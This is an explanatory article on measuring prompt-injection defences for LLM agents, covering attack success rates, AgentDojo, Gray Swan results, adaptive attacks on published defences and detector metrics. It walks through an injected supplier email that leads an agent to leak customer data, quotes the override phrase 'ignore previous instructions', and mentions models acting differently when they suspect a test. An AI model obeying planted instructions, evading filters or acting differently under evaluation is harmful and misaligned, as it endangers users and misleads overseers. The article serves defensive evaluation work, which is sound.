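# Metrics for evaluating security controls in LLM agent systems

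## LLM agents, their security controls and the basic counts

An LLM agent is a large language model run in a loop. The model reads some content, decides on a step, calls a software tool to carry it out, and reads what the tool returns. Companies use agents to answer email, write and run code, fill in web forms and move money. A security control is a mechanism that prevents, detects or limits a harmful act by or through such an agent. The metrics for these controls are mostly plain counts and ratios, such as how many attacks a filter caught, how many harmless emails it held up, or how many forged payments went through. Two people can get very different numbers for the same control, usually because they divided by different totals.

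### The agent loop and prompt injection

The model in an LLM agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes it content and carries out the tool calls it writes. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also includes memory and stored state in the harness. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, divides the agent's loop into four steps: plan, select a tool, execute, and update the state. The steps repeat until the agent reaches its goal, runs out of budget or refuses.

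A hypothetical office assistant reads a company's email, queries the customer database, sends mail and makes payments. Each day it runs 10,000 sessions, each a complete run for one user, and reads 100,000 tool results, which are emails, database rows and payment confirmations. Ten of these results contain an instruction that an attacker planted. When an employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's supplier mail, the model plans to fetch the new messages and writes a call to the mail tool. The harness runs the call and adds the messages to the model's context, the accumulated text from which the model produces its next step.

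In a prompt injection attack, the attacker writes an instruction into content the agent will read, hoping the model will obey it as if the user had given it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) separates direct injection, which arrives in the user's own message, from indirect injection, which arrives in a webpage, document, email or tool response. Indirect injection matters most for the office assistant, since anyone who can email the company can try it. Besides causing a wrong answer, the injected text can change which tool the model picks, what values it passes to the tool, and how it interprets later results.

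*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) argues that prompt injection may never have a cure like the one for SQL injection. Programmers who know SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, often expect one. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that a properly built database query keeps commands and data apart, so the engine can never run the data as a command. A language model has no such partition. It predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far, so a line hidden in a job applicant's CV is part of the same input as the recruiter's instructions. David C advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks and distrusting any product that promises to stop them. Google likewise describes indirect injection as something one does not solve and move on from.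 If that is right, every control leaves some risk, which has to be measured.

### One planted email, four stages

An operator can put controls at four stages: input (what the model reads), reasoning (its plans and stated goals), tool use (its actions) and output (its final answers, links and notes written to memory). Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* lists defences for the Gemini assistant at all four. Classifiers screen the input for injected content, "security thought reinforcement" is applied to the reasoning, the user is asked to confirm some actions, and a final step cleans up formatting and suspicious links in the output.

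Suppose an attacker writes to the company posing as a supplier. The attacker thanks the accounts team for their patience, asks the assistant to confirm some customers' contact details by reply, and gives a new bank account for this month's invoice. This message is modelled on a real example in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). The real message opened as a friendly follow-up about restructuring documents and listed some office chores, then claimed that the reader's assistant had full authorization to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing against ChatGPT, it worked 50% of the time with one particular user request.

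At the input stage, a filter scores the email before it reaches the context. The harness might drop a suspicious item, or keep it and attach a warning, as Anthropic does in its coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI doubts that filters catch fully developed attacks of this sort, because the filter has to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. In this example, the filter passes the email because suppliers do sometimes change banks.

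The model then plans to summarise the mail, look up the customers, reply with their details and pay the invoice. A reasoning check compares this plan with the employee's request, "Deal with the supplier mail". The request is vague enough to cover every step, so the check flags nothing. It might have flagged a plan that explicitly mentioned sending private data to a stranger, but a model may not write its plan that explicitly.

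The assistant then makes three tool calls. The database query is routine and goes through. The payment fails because a permission rule allows transfers only to accounts on an approved list, and nothing in the email can change that list. The reply with the customers' details succeeds because the operator's rule lets the assistant email anyone who has recently written to the company, including the attacker.

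At the output stage, the assistant writes its summary for the employee. The email had also asked for a "reference link", and the model included one whose address contains a customer's phone number, so clicking it would send the number to the attacker's server. A link check removes it. The assistant also saves a note to memory with the supplier's "new" account. Nothing screens memory writes, so next month's session will start from that note. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can act on a false premise in this way long after its source has gone.

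The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach their goal, so an evaluator has to define the goal before running the test. If an attack extracts data but fails to transfer money, for example, whether it succeeded depends on how the goal was defined.

### Scores and rules

The two kinds of control in that story fail differently. The input filter is a learned control, in which a model scores each item and some of the scores will be wrong. The approved-accounts list is deterministic. It returns the same result for the same request every time, so running it a thousand times on one forged payment adds nothing to running it once. A rule fails when it is mistaken, like the mail rule above, or when some route never passes through it, like the memory write. The second failure is a gap in coverage, which is the share of the agent's actions or routes to action that a control can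 check.

David C favors deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do. That is reasonable for a payment limit, but deterministic safeguards can still be weak. A deny-list that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" is deterministic, and attackers can evade it by rephrasing. Rules can also be weak because users write them too broadly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules pre-approving some shell commands, and that most of these rules were so broad that they let the agent run more or less arbitrary code. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier handles approvals instead of the user, sets such rules aside. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that any list of rules to set aside will be incomplete.

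### The four outcomes of a detector

A detector scores each item and flags it if the score passes an operating threshold. Each item is either an attack or harmless, and is either flagged or not, so there are four possible outcomes. The planted email was a miss, meaning an attack that the filter did not flag. Suppose that on the same day the filter caught the other nine injections and also flagged 100 harmless tool results.

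| | Carries an injection | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 (hits, or true positives) | 100 (false alarms, or false positives) | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 (miss, or false negative) | 99,890 (correct passes, or true negatives) | 99,891 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The standard rates each divide one cell or total by another:

- Detection rate, also called recall or true-positive rate: hits over all attacks, 9/10 = 90%. The remaining 10% is the miss rate.
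- False-alarm rate, or false-positive rate: false alarms over all harmless items, 100/99,990, or about 0.1%.
- Precision: hits over everything flagged, 9/109, or about 8%.
- Base rate: attacks over everything screened, 10/100,000 = 0.01%.

So the filter catches 90% of that day's attacks, but about 92% of what it flags is harmless. Attacks are so rare that even a tiny false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than detected attacks. Overall accuracy, the share of items the filter classifies correctly, is misleading here because a filter that never flags anything would score 99.99%.

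Precision is also easier for an operator to measure than the detection rate. Someone can read the 109 flagged items in an afternoon and calculate the precision. The flagged items aren't enough to calculate the detection rate, because the tenth attack email is unflagged, along with 99,890 harmless items. The table is complete only because the assistant is invented. For a real assistant, evaluators need a test set in which they already know which items are attacks.

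Anthropic has published error rates for its auto-mode classifier, which checks actions rather than incoming text. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the full system blocked 0.4% of benign actions. It missed nine of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized, or 17%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, it missed 5.7%. The miss rate therefore depends on the test cases as well as the detector. The 17% figure is poor evidence about planted emails because it concerns an overeager agent with no attacker involved. Precision can't be calculated from these figures, since the dangerous and ordinary actions came from separate collections and the figures don't include the proportion of each in live use.

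### Items, attempts, scenarios, sessions

The office assistant's 0.1% false-alarm rate is per item. If the 100 false alarms fall in 100 different sessions, they interrupt 1% of the day's sessions, which is the rate that matters to staff. Similarly, the injections make up 0.01% of items but could affect 0.1% of sessions. If a percentage is given without its unit, readers can easily misjudge it by a factor of ten.

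For attacks the gap can be larger. An attempt is one try by an attacker; a scenario is one test task with a fixed attack goal, on which evaluators usually make several attempts. Anthropic commissioned a test from a firm called Trajectory Labs with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each, 720 in all. Anthropic reports that 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in a mode that reviews actions automatically. That is 42 attempts. They could all lie in five scenarios, which would mean that 7% of scenarios broke at least once, or they could lie in 42 different ones, which would make it 58%. The headline percentage is compatible with either. An attacker who can send the same email ten times cares about the scenario figure. (Against three Claude models in auto mode no attempt succeeded, and zero is zero in any unit.)

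A public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI shows the same thing at scale. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes. All 13 models in the competition were successfully attacked at least once, so the attacks succeeded in about 3% of attempts but against 100% of models.

Sometimes a metric's unit is clear only from its definition. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define an unsafe action rate as the share of scenarios with at least one policy violation, and a policy adherence rate as the share of individual actions that comply. An agent that takes 20 actions in each of 100 scenarios, and breaks policy exactly once in each, has an unsafe action rate of 100% and a policy adherence rate of 95%.

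It is harder to spot when a rate's denominator is a selected sample. In Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of them refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also compared sessions drawn from a pool that a safety system had already flagged for review. In that comparison, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Because of how the sessions were selected, 2.4% is not the rate of harm in ordinary use, and it is not comparable with the 11% of commands that auto mode let through.

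### What a measure is a measure of

Security teams had these problems before agents existed. In *Measurement Guide for Information Security*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri (2024) ask for standardized units and suggest that an organization record each measure's scope, formula, target and data source. They also sort measures into four types, which fit the office assistant fairly well.

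| Type | What it measures | Example for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | How far a control is in place | Share of mail connections with the input filter turned on |
| Effectiveness | Whether the control achieves what it should | Share of planted test emails that the filter flags |
| Efficiency | How quickly the control gives useful feedback and people act on it | Minutes from the first flag to the suspension of payment rights |
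| Impact | What security does for the organization's mission and money | Money lost to forged payment requests in a quarter, plus the cost of cleaning up |

"Efficiency" is a trap for readers from machine learning, who will think of computing cost. Schroeder and colleagues mean timeliness; cost-effectiveness falls under impact.

Implementation measures are the easiest to collect, but they don't show whether a control works. A filter has to be on to catch anything, but it can be on for 100% of mail connections and still detect nothing if its threshold is set so high that no email can reach it. Impact measures can also mislead. A quarter without a forged payment might mean that the controls held, or only that nobody tried to forge one.

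## Attack success and task completion across the whole agent

Operators learn little from a quarter without attacks, so evaluators attack the agent themselves. They plant an injection where the agent will read it, let the agent run, and check whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the agent completed the user's task. This method tests the model, the harness and any active controls as one system, so it can show that the office assistant paid a forged invoice, but not which control should have stopped the payment.

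### Counting successful attacks

Suppose an evaluator writes 40 scenarios for the office assistant. In one of them, an employee asks for a summary of the supplier mail and the attacker wants customers' phone numbers. The evaluator makes 200 attempts at each scenario, 8,000 in all. Eighty attempts succeed, and they fall in ten scenarios. The attack success rate (ASR) then has three forms:

- Attempt-level ASR: successful attempts over all attempts, here 80/8,000 = 1%.
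- Scenario-level ASR: scenarios with at least one success over all scenarios, here 10/40 = 25%.
- ASR at k: the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within k attempts at a scenario, averaged over the scenarios.

In this test, ASR at 1 is the attempt-level rate and ASR at 200 is the scenario-level rate. More attempts can raise the scenario-level rate but not lower it, so the rate means little without the number of attempts.

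The evaluator can calculate the values in between without more runs. If c of the n attempts at a scenario succeeded, a random sample of k attempts from those n contains at least one success with probability 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three successes in 200 attempts, this probability is 21% at k = 15.

In the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues usually required a successful attack to meet two conditions. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a judge scored whether the agent's final reply hid the attack from the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid the attack in about 53% of those, for an overall attack success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the attack in only 23.7% of the attempts where it took the harmful action. Its overall rate was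 0.5%, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. An operator worried about forged payments would want the 2% figure, because the money is lost even if the agent tells the user about the attack.

The attack success rate also depends on the denominator. In Dziemian and colleagues' study, participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. The overall rate of about 3% is per try, so a successful try that nobody submitted counts as a failure. The rate per submission was 12.8%.

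### Task completion and AgentDojo

An agent that refuses every request or crashes has an ASR of zero. The remedy is to report task completion alongside attack success, a practice that goes back to *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark has four simulated environments (an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank), with tools the agent can call and dummy data to work on. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. It pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 144 security cases for the bank (16 tasks and nine goals) and 629 across all four environments.

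Debenedetti and colleagues define three measures on these:

- Benign utility, or simply utility: the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present.
- Utility under attack: the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.
- Targeted ASR: the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Four invented versions of the office assistant show why an operator needs all three.

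| Version of the assistant | Utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops work at anything odd | 85% | 10% | 0% |
| Usually ignores injections and carries on | 85% | 80% | 2% |
| Obeys whatever it reads | 85% | 15% | 80% |

Anyone who can email the company can halt its accounts department if it uses the assistant that stops at anything odd. Only utility under attack captures this problem, because the assistant scores very well on utility and attack success rate (ASR). Whether it is better than the assistant with the 2% ASR depends on how much harm a stoppage does compared with a successful attack. That differs between operators, so no combined score can rank the two assistants correctly for all of them.

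AgentDojo checks whether a task succeeded using a program that compares the state of the environment before and after the run. Some earlier benchmarks used a language model as the judge. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

In the original 2024 results, which are now out of date, the best models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks with no attack present, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases. One finding is still useful for interpreting an ASR. More capable models were easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even after accepting them. A low ASR can therefore result from incompetence, which would also show up as a low utility score. The link between capability and vulnerability may have been specific to the models of the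 time. Among the 13 models in the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues found a weak, statistically insignificant correlation in the opposite direction.

AgentDojo is now used mainly as a framework for running new attacks. Its own attacks no longer separate good defences from bad ones, and Dziemian and colleagues note that it covers neither coding agents nor agents that operate a screen. Anthropic says its models have saturated most public injection benchmarks. The practice of reporting attack success and task completion together has not lasted as well. The prompt-injection tables in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 give attack success but not how much legitimate work the agent finished under attack. Anthropic reports task performance elsewhere in the card, but on different tasks and without an attacker.

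### One attempt and many

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, an attacker fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so ASR at k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

The Opus 5 card contains enough detail to test the formula. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios with Anthropic's additional safeguards off. With the model's extended thinking on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. The formula gives a 1 − 0.9944^200, or about 67%, chance of breaking each scenario, so the expected total is 27 of the 40, but Shade broke 13. If the formula were right, the total would typically vary by about three between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain a shortfall of 14.

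Other published figures allow the same comparison. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan results for that model at one, ten and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from a system card that Anthropic published in February 2026.

| Test | Rate at one attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40) |
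| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | 100% | 58% (23 of 40) |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Anthropic's February 2026 card | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates every time because p varies between scenarios. In the Opus 5 test, 0.56% of 8,000 attempts is about 45 successes, which fell in 13 scenarios, an average of between three and four each. If the attacker's chance was about 1.7% per attempt in those 13 scenarios and close to zero in the other 27, the average would still be 0.56%, and 200 attempts at each scenario would be expected to break 12 or 13 of them. These rates were chosen to fit the result, but the Opus 4.8 result is hard to explain unless p varies. Shade succeeded against Opus 4.8 about 560 times, but in 17 of the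 40 scenarios all 200 attempts failed. At a uniform 7% success rate, the chance of that happening in any given scenario would have been less than one in a million.

The formula overestimates the scenario-level attack success rate when p varies across scenarios. Because (1 − p)^k is convex in p, its average across those scenarios is higher than its value at the average p, so more scenarios withstand all k attempts than the formula predicts. The gap is small when the predicted rate is low and grows as the prediction nears 100%, as the two rows for Opus 4.5 show. This argument assumes that attempts within a scenario are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure could in principle exceed the predicted rate. If each of 40 scenarios had one success in 200 attempts, the attempt-level rate would be 0.5% and the scenario-level rate would be 100%.

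Participants in the Gray Swan competition made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, and 0.5% succeeded. They broke 13 of the 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly, they should have broken about 30, though this estimate is rough because they did not. Over the same period, total successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. This is compatible with the small number of broken scenarios, because participants who find a weak scenario can keep breaking it.

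Attack success also varies with the kind of work the agent does. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ASR was 16.2% when it operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks, compared with 8.9% when it called tools directly. The combined figure is therefore a poor guide for a company that uses its agent only for tool calls.

The average over scenarios is nearly irrelevant when an attacker can choose which scenario to attack. If "pay the supplier's invoice" is one of the weak scenarios, the 27 in which no attack succeeded do not protect the office assistant. Because the successful attacks are concentrated in 13 of the 40 scenarios, the defender has fewer to examine, provided the evaluator publishes the rate for each one.

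### How the attacker sets the number

ASR measures a contest, so a better attacker raises it even when the agent stays the same. Anthropic shows by how much in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. It first repeated the Shade coding test with an attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then built a stronger version, trained for longer and on a more varied set of attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each. These are the results without Anthropic's injection probes, a control that inspects tool results before the model acts on them:

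| Model, with thinking on | Earlier attacker: attempts | Earlier attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31/40 | 56.87% | 38/40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31/40 | 86.87% | 40/40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27/40 | 90.93% | 40/40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7/40 | 19.47% | 36/40 |

Fable 5.1's attack success rate rose from 9.26% in the earlier test to 56.87% in the stronger one, but all the successes in the stronger test came from Opus 4.8, an older model to which a safety classifier had diverted requests. Sonnet 5 gives a cleaner comparison because it answered every request itself in the earlier test. Its rate rose about 65-fold against the stronger attacker.

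The ranking also changed with the stronger attacker. Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 under the earlier attacker but came last under the stronger one, while Sonnet 5 came first both times. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a weak attacker ranks models correctly.

Both attackers had trained on the test scenarios. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker's position highly permissive and regards the result as a stress test, not an estimate of what real attackers achieve. It also plans to use this attacker for its main coding benchmark from now on. Anyone who compares a future card with an older one without noticing the change will think the models have become much easier to attack.

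Small changes in the test setup also affect results. Gray Swan found that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had let the Claude 5 models think, because a default setting had changed. In the computer-use test, Opus 5's rate under that label was 0.39% in July and 3.57% in September with the setting corrected, but the September run also used different safeguards.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

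A static test replays a fixed set of attacks against each new agent. An adaptive test lets the attacker revise the attacks after seeing how the agent or its controls respond. Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark lies between them. People write the attacks adaptively during public competitions, Gray Swan selects attacks that worked on several models, and evaluators then replay those attacks against models that were not in the competition.

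In July 2026, the version of the benchmark that Anthropic used had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5, compared with 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model from any other company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the figure for Opus 5 had risen to 4.8%. Anthropic had also changed the tested configuration by switching on blocking classifiers that pass some requests to an older model. The published figures do not show how much each change contributed to the increase. For two other models, the older model's answers were no easier to attack on this benchmark than the newer model's own, which suggests that the new attacks were responsible, but Anthropic does not report this comparison for Opus 5.

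The choice of attacks also affects the score. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and replayed them against every model. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. The attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never succeeded against Opus 4.5. A benchmark made mostly of attacks that broke weak models will therefore make strong models look more secure than they are. Gray Swan partly counters this by preferring attacks that transfer between models. Scores are also biased against models that took part in the competition, because some of the attacks were written specifically for them. In September, Anthropic dropped those models from its comparison.

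ASR can depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Opus 4.5's ASR was 0.5% across all attempts in the competition, 2.5% against the curated set of successful attacks and, according to The Decoder, 4.7% for a single "very strong" attack.

### The Attacker Moves Second

The best-known case against static testing comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Most of the defences had ASRs near zero in their original evaluations. Some target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and others target prompt injection. Three rely on wording added to the prompt, three on extra training of the model, four on filters, and two on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

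Each automated attack runs a loop that proposes candidate texts, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the promising ones to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the candidates and a genetic algorithm selects among them. Another uses reinforcement learning to train the language model that writes the attacks, and a third uses the target model's gradients to guide the search. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand to rule out attacks that had only exploited flaws in the scoring.

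Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content to keep the model on task, and Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text. On AgentDojo, the benchmark's static attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with the static attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's goal, inviting a stranger into the company's Slack, as a credential check that the assistant had to finish before it could do what the user had asked. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this attack, because the attack presents its goal as a necessary step in that request.

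Most of the adaptive attack success rates across the 12 defences were above 90%. These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure and the procedures differ. On a subset of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human attackers 100%, but the human figure is for hundreds of people collectively, so it is closer to an ASR at a very large k than to the success rate of one skilled attacker.

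The usual reply is that such attackers have far more access than real ones. Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has plenty of computing power, and in some tests they give the attacker a filter's confidence score. Anthropic says of its own adaptive tests that a real attacker usually doesn't know the target deployment and can't practise on it, and that each repeated attempt raises the risk of detection. In the Gray Swan competition, participants could see the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as the frequency of real-world attacks.

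This reply is right that multiplying a 95% ASR by the number of suspicious emails a company receives would not give the number of successful attacks. It is less persuasive as a defence of the controls. Against MELON, one of the two defences with a secret check, the search reached 76% with no explicit knowledge of how the defence worked and 95% with full knowledge, so secrecy reduced the ASR by only 19 points. Attackers also don't always need to practise on the real target. The earlier Shade attacker had trained against older Claude models, but it still broke 27 of 40 scenarios when Gray Swan ran it unchanged against the September configuration of Opus 5. An attacker can develop an injection on their own copy of a product, then send it once to each of a thousand companies, none of which would see repeated attempts.

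Static tests are still useful because a known attack that starts working again after an update is a clear sign of a regression, and a fixed set of attacks is easy enough to replay before every release. But a low static ASR is poor evidence that a control will hold against someone who has studied it. Even a low adaptive ASR shows only that the tested attacker failed with the budget it had. As Nasr and colleagues write, a defence evaluation should try as hard as possible to break the defence and fail.

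### Zero breaks and small samples

When Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent with its strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. That sample is too small to support the news headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

If the true share of breakable scenarios is q, the chance of drawing 129 scenarios at random and finding none that breaks is (1 − q)^129. This chance falls to 5% when q is 2.3%, so 2.3% is the 95% upper bound. For zero events in n trials, 3/n is a quick approximation of this bound. If the office assistant faced a thousand different attack situations of this kind, 23 of them could be breakable and the test would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of a clean result.

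Counting attempts instead of scenarios makes the upper bound on attack success look tighter than it is. Professional red-teamers' attacks ran ten times in each scenario, which makes 1,290 attempts and an apparent upper bound of 0.23%. That calculation treats ten attempts at one scenario as being as informative as one attempt at each of ten scenarios, but they are less informative because success concentrates in weak scenarios. The extra attempts improve the estimate for the tested scenarios but provide almost no information about others.

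Even the 2.3% bound holds only if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations the agent will face, and they were not. Anthropic curated them and chose environments in which the agent was certain to see the attack, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing. But the scenarios could not include attacks that people have yet to invent. The bound accounts only for sampling error, which is a less serious concern than whether the scenarios represent what the agent will face.

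The same problem affects rates above zero. Dziemian and colleagues report an ASR of 3.13% for computer-use agents, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.96% to 3.31%. The interval is narrow because participants made so many attempts, but those attempts covered only eight scenarios, and a few skilled participants strongly influenced the results. The rate for a different set of eight scenarios could easily fall outside that range. In Anthropic's computer-use test, Shade broke one of 14 scenarios against Opus 5. If those 14 were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of breakable scenarios would run from about 0.2% to 34%.

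Resampling whole scenarios gives a more realistic interval for an attempt-level rate. The evaluator draws 40 scenarios at random from the 40 tested, allowing duplicates, recalculates the ASR, and repeats this several thousand times. The spread of the results reflects how much the ASR depends on a few weak scenarios. With only eight scenarios, even this interval is unreliable.

### Comparing the companies' scores

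OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "defender success rate" of 99.79% against indirect prompt injection, up from 96.23%. That is equivalent to an ASR of 0.21% per query. Anthropic's July figure for a single attempt against Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark was 0.2%. The similarity between these two ASRs means almost nothing.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Opus 5 (July) |
|---|---|---|
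| Source of attacks | GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker | Gray Swan's public competition |
| Score | Average success of the defender per query | Probability of a successful attack within 1, 10 and 15 attempts |
| Link to training | OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red | Attacks collected by an outside company |

The link to training is the most awkward of these differences. OpenAI describes GPT-Red as a model that sends an attack, observes the response and tries again, and says it builds GPT-Red directly into the training of its production models. A high score against GPT-Red shows that the training worked on the kind of attack it was meant for, but not whether the robustness extends to other attackers. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacker kept out of training, but it describes no such split for the 99.79% figure.

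An average per query also doesn't show whether failures concentrate in a few kinds of task. OpenAI publishes a stricter measure for jailbreaks, under which the model passes only if it withstands all n attempts. This measure equals one minus ASR at n and would also be useful for the injection results.

The Gray Swan benchmark is a better basis for comparing companies' models, and OpenAI had Gray Swan test Astra too. Two scores on it are comparable only if the companies used the same edition and the same safeguards. Anthropic's own charts don't ensure that the safeguards match. In July, it ran Claude models without additional safeguards but tested other companies' models through their public interfaces, which may include some.

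Successive models from one company can be just as hard to compare. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), early testing showed about 55% fewer blocked requests than with Fable 5.1. When Fable blocks a request, an older model answers instead. All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 were against this older model, so fewer blocks could lower the ASR of Fable 5.2 even if the new model resisted injections no better. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would have to run both models with the same classifier settings and report which model answered each request.

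Test awareness in the newest models can also distort ASR, whatever denominator is used. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any earlier recent Claude model except its twin, Mythos 5.2, and that Anthropic finds its real-world behavior harder to predict as a result. The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. If a model is more careful with a suspicious email when it suspects a test, its measured ASR will be lower than its ASR in deployment. Neither company has published an estimate of this difference for prompt injection.

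## Measuring input controls

Because tests of the whole agent don't show which control failed, evaluators also test the input filter separately. They run it on tool results labeled harmless or injected and compare its scores with the labels. This takes little compute because no agent has to run. It also measures false alarms, which attack success rate (ASR) leaves out.

### From score to flag

An injection detector gives each tool result a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the default operating threshold is often 0.5. Most detectors produce the score in one of these ways:

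- A text classifier is a small language model that developers have trained on labelled attacks and harmless text.
- A probe is a simple classifier that works on the agent model's own activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing the text.
- A judge is a general-purpose language model. The harness gives it the user's request and the tool result, and asks whether the result tries to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for. The probability of a "yes" is the score.

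*PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) builds a simple probe from about 30 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair breaks the agent's rules and the other keeps them. The average difference in the model's activations between the two prompts is a direction, v. For a new prompt with activations h, the score at one layer is h·v/‖v‖, which measures how far h points along v, and the detector combines the scores from several layers. Wang and colleagues apply this mainly to users' queries, but a probe for tool results can work in the same way.

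Once the harness has flagged a result, it can remove the text, pass it on with a warning, stop the run and ask a person, or send the text to a slower, more accurate second check. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) have this last use in mind for probes in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. The harm from an error depends on which response the harness uses. Removing a harmless result will often make the user's task fail. A mistaken warning does much less harm, but the model may ignore a correct warning and follow the injection. A filter that detects 90% of injections and only adds warnings may therefore stop far fewer than 90%.

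### Good ranking, useless threshold

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector's scores rank attacks above harmless items. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, counting ties as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

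An operator has to pick one threshold, usually a strict one, because nearly everything an agent reads is harmless. Evaluators therefore also report the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, commonly 1%. They set the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of harmless items, then measure the share of attacks that score above it.

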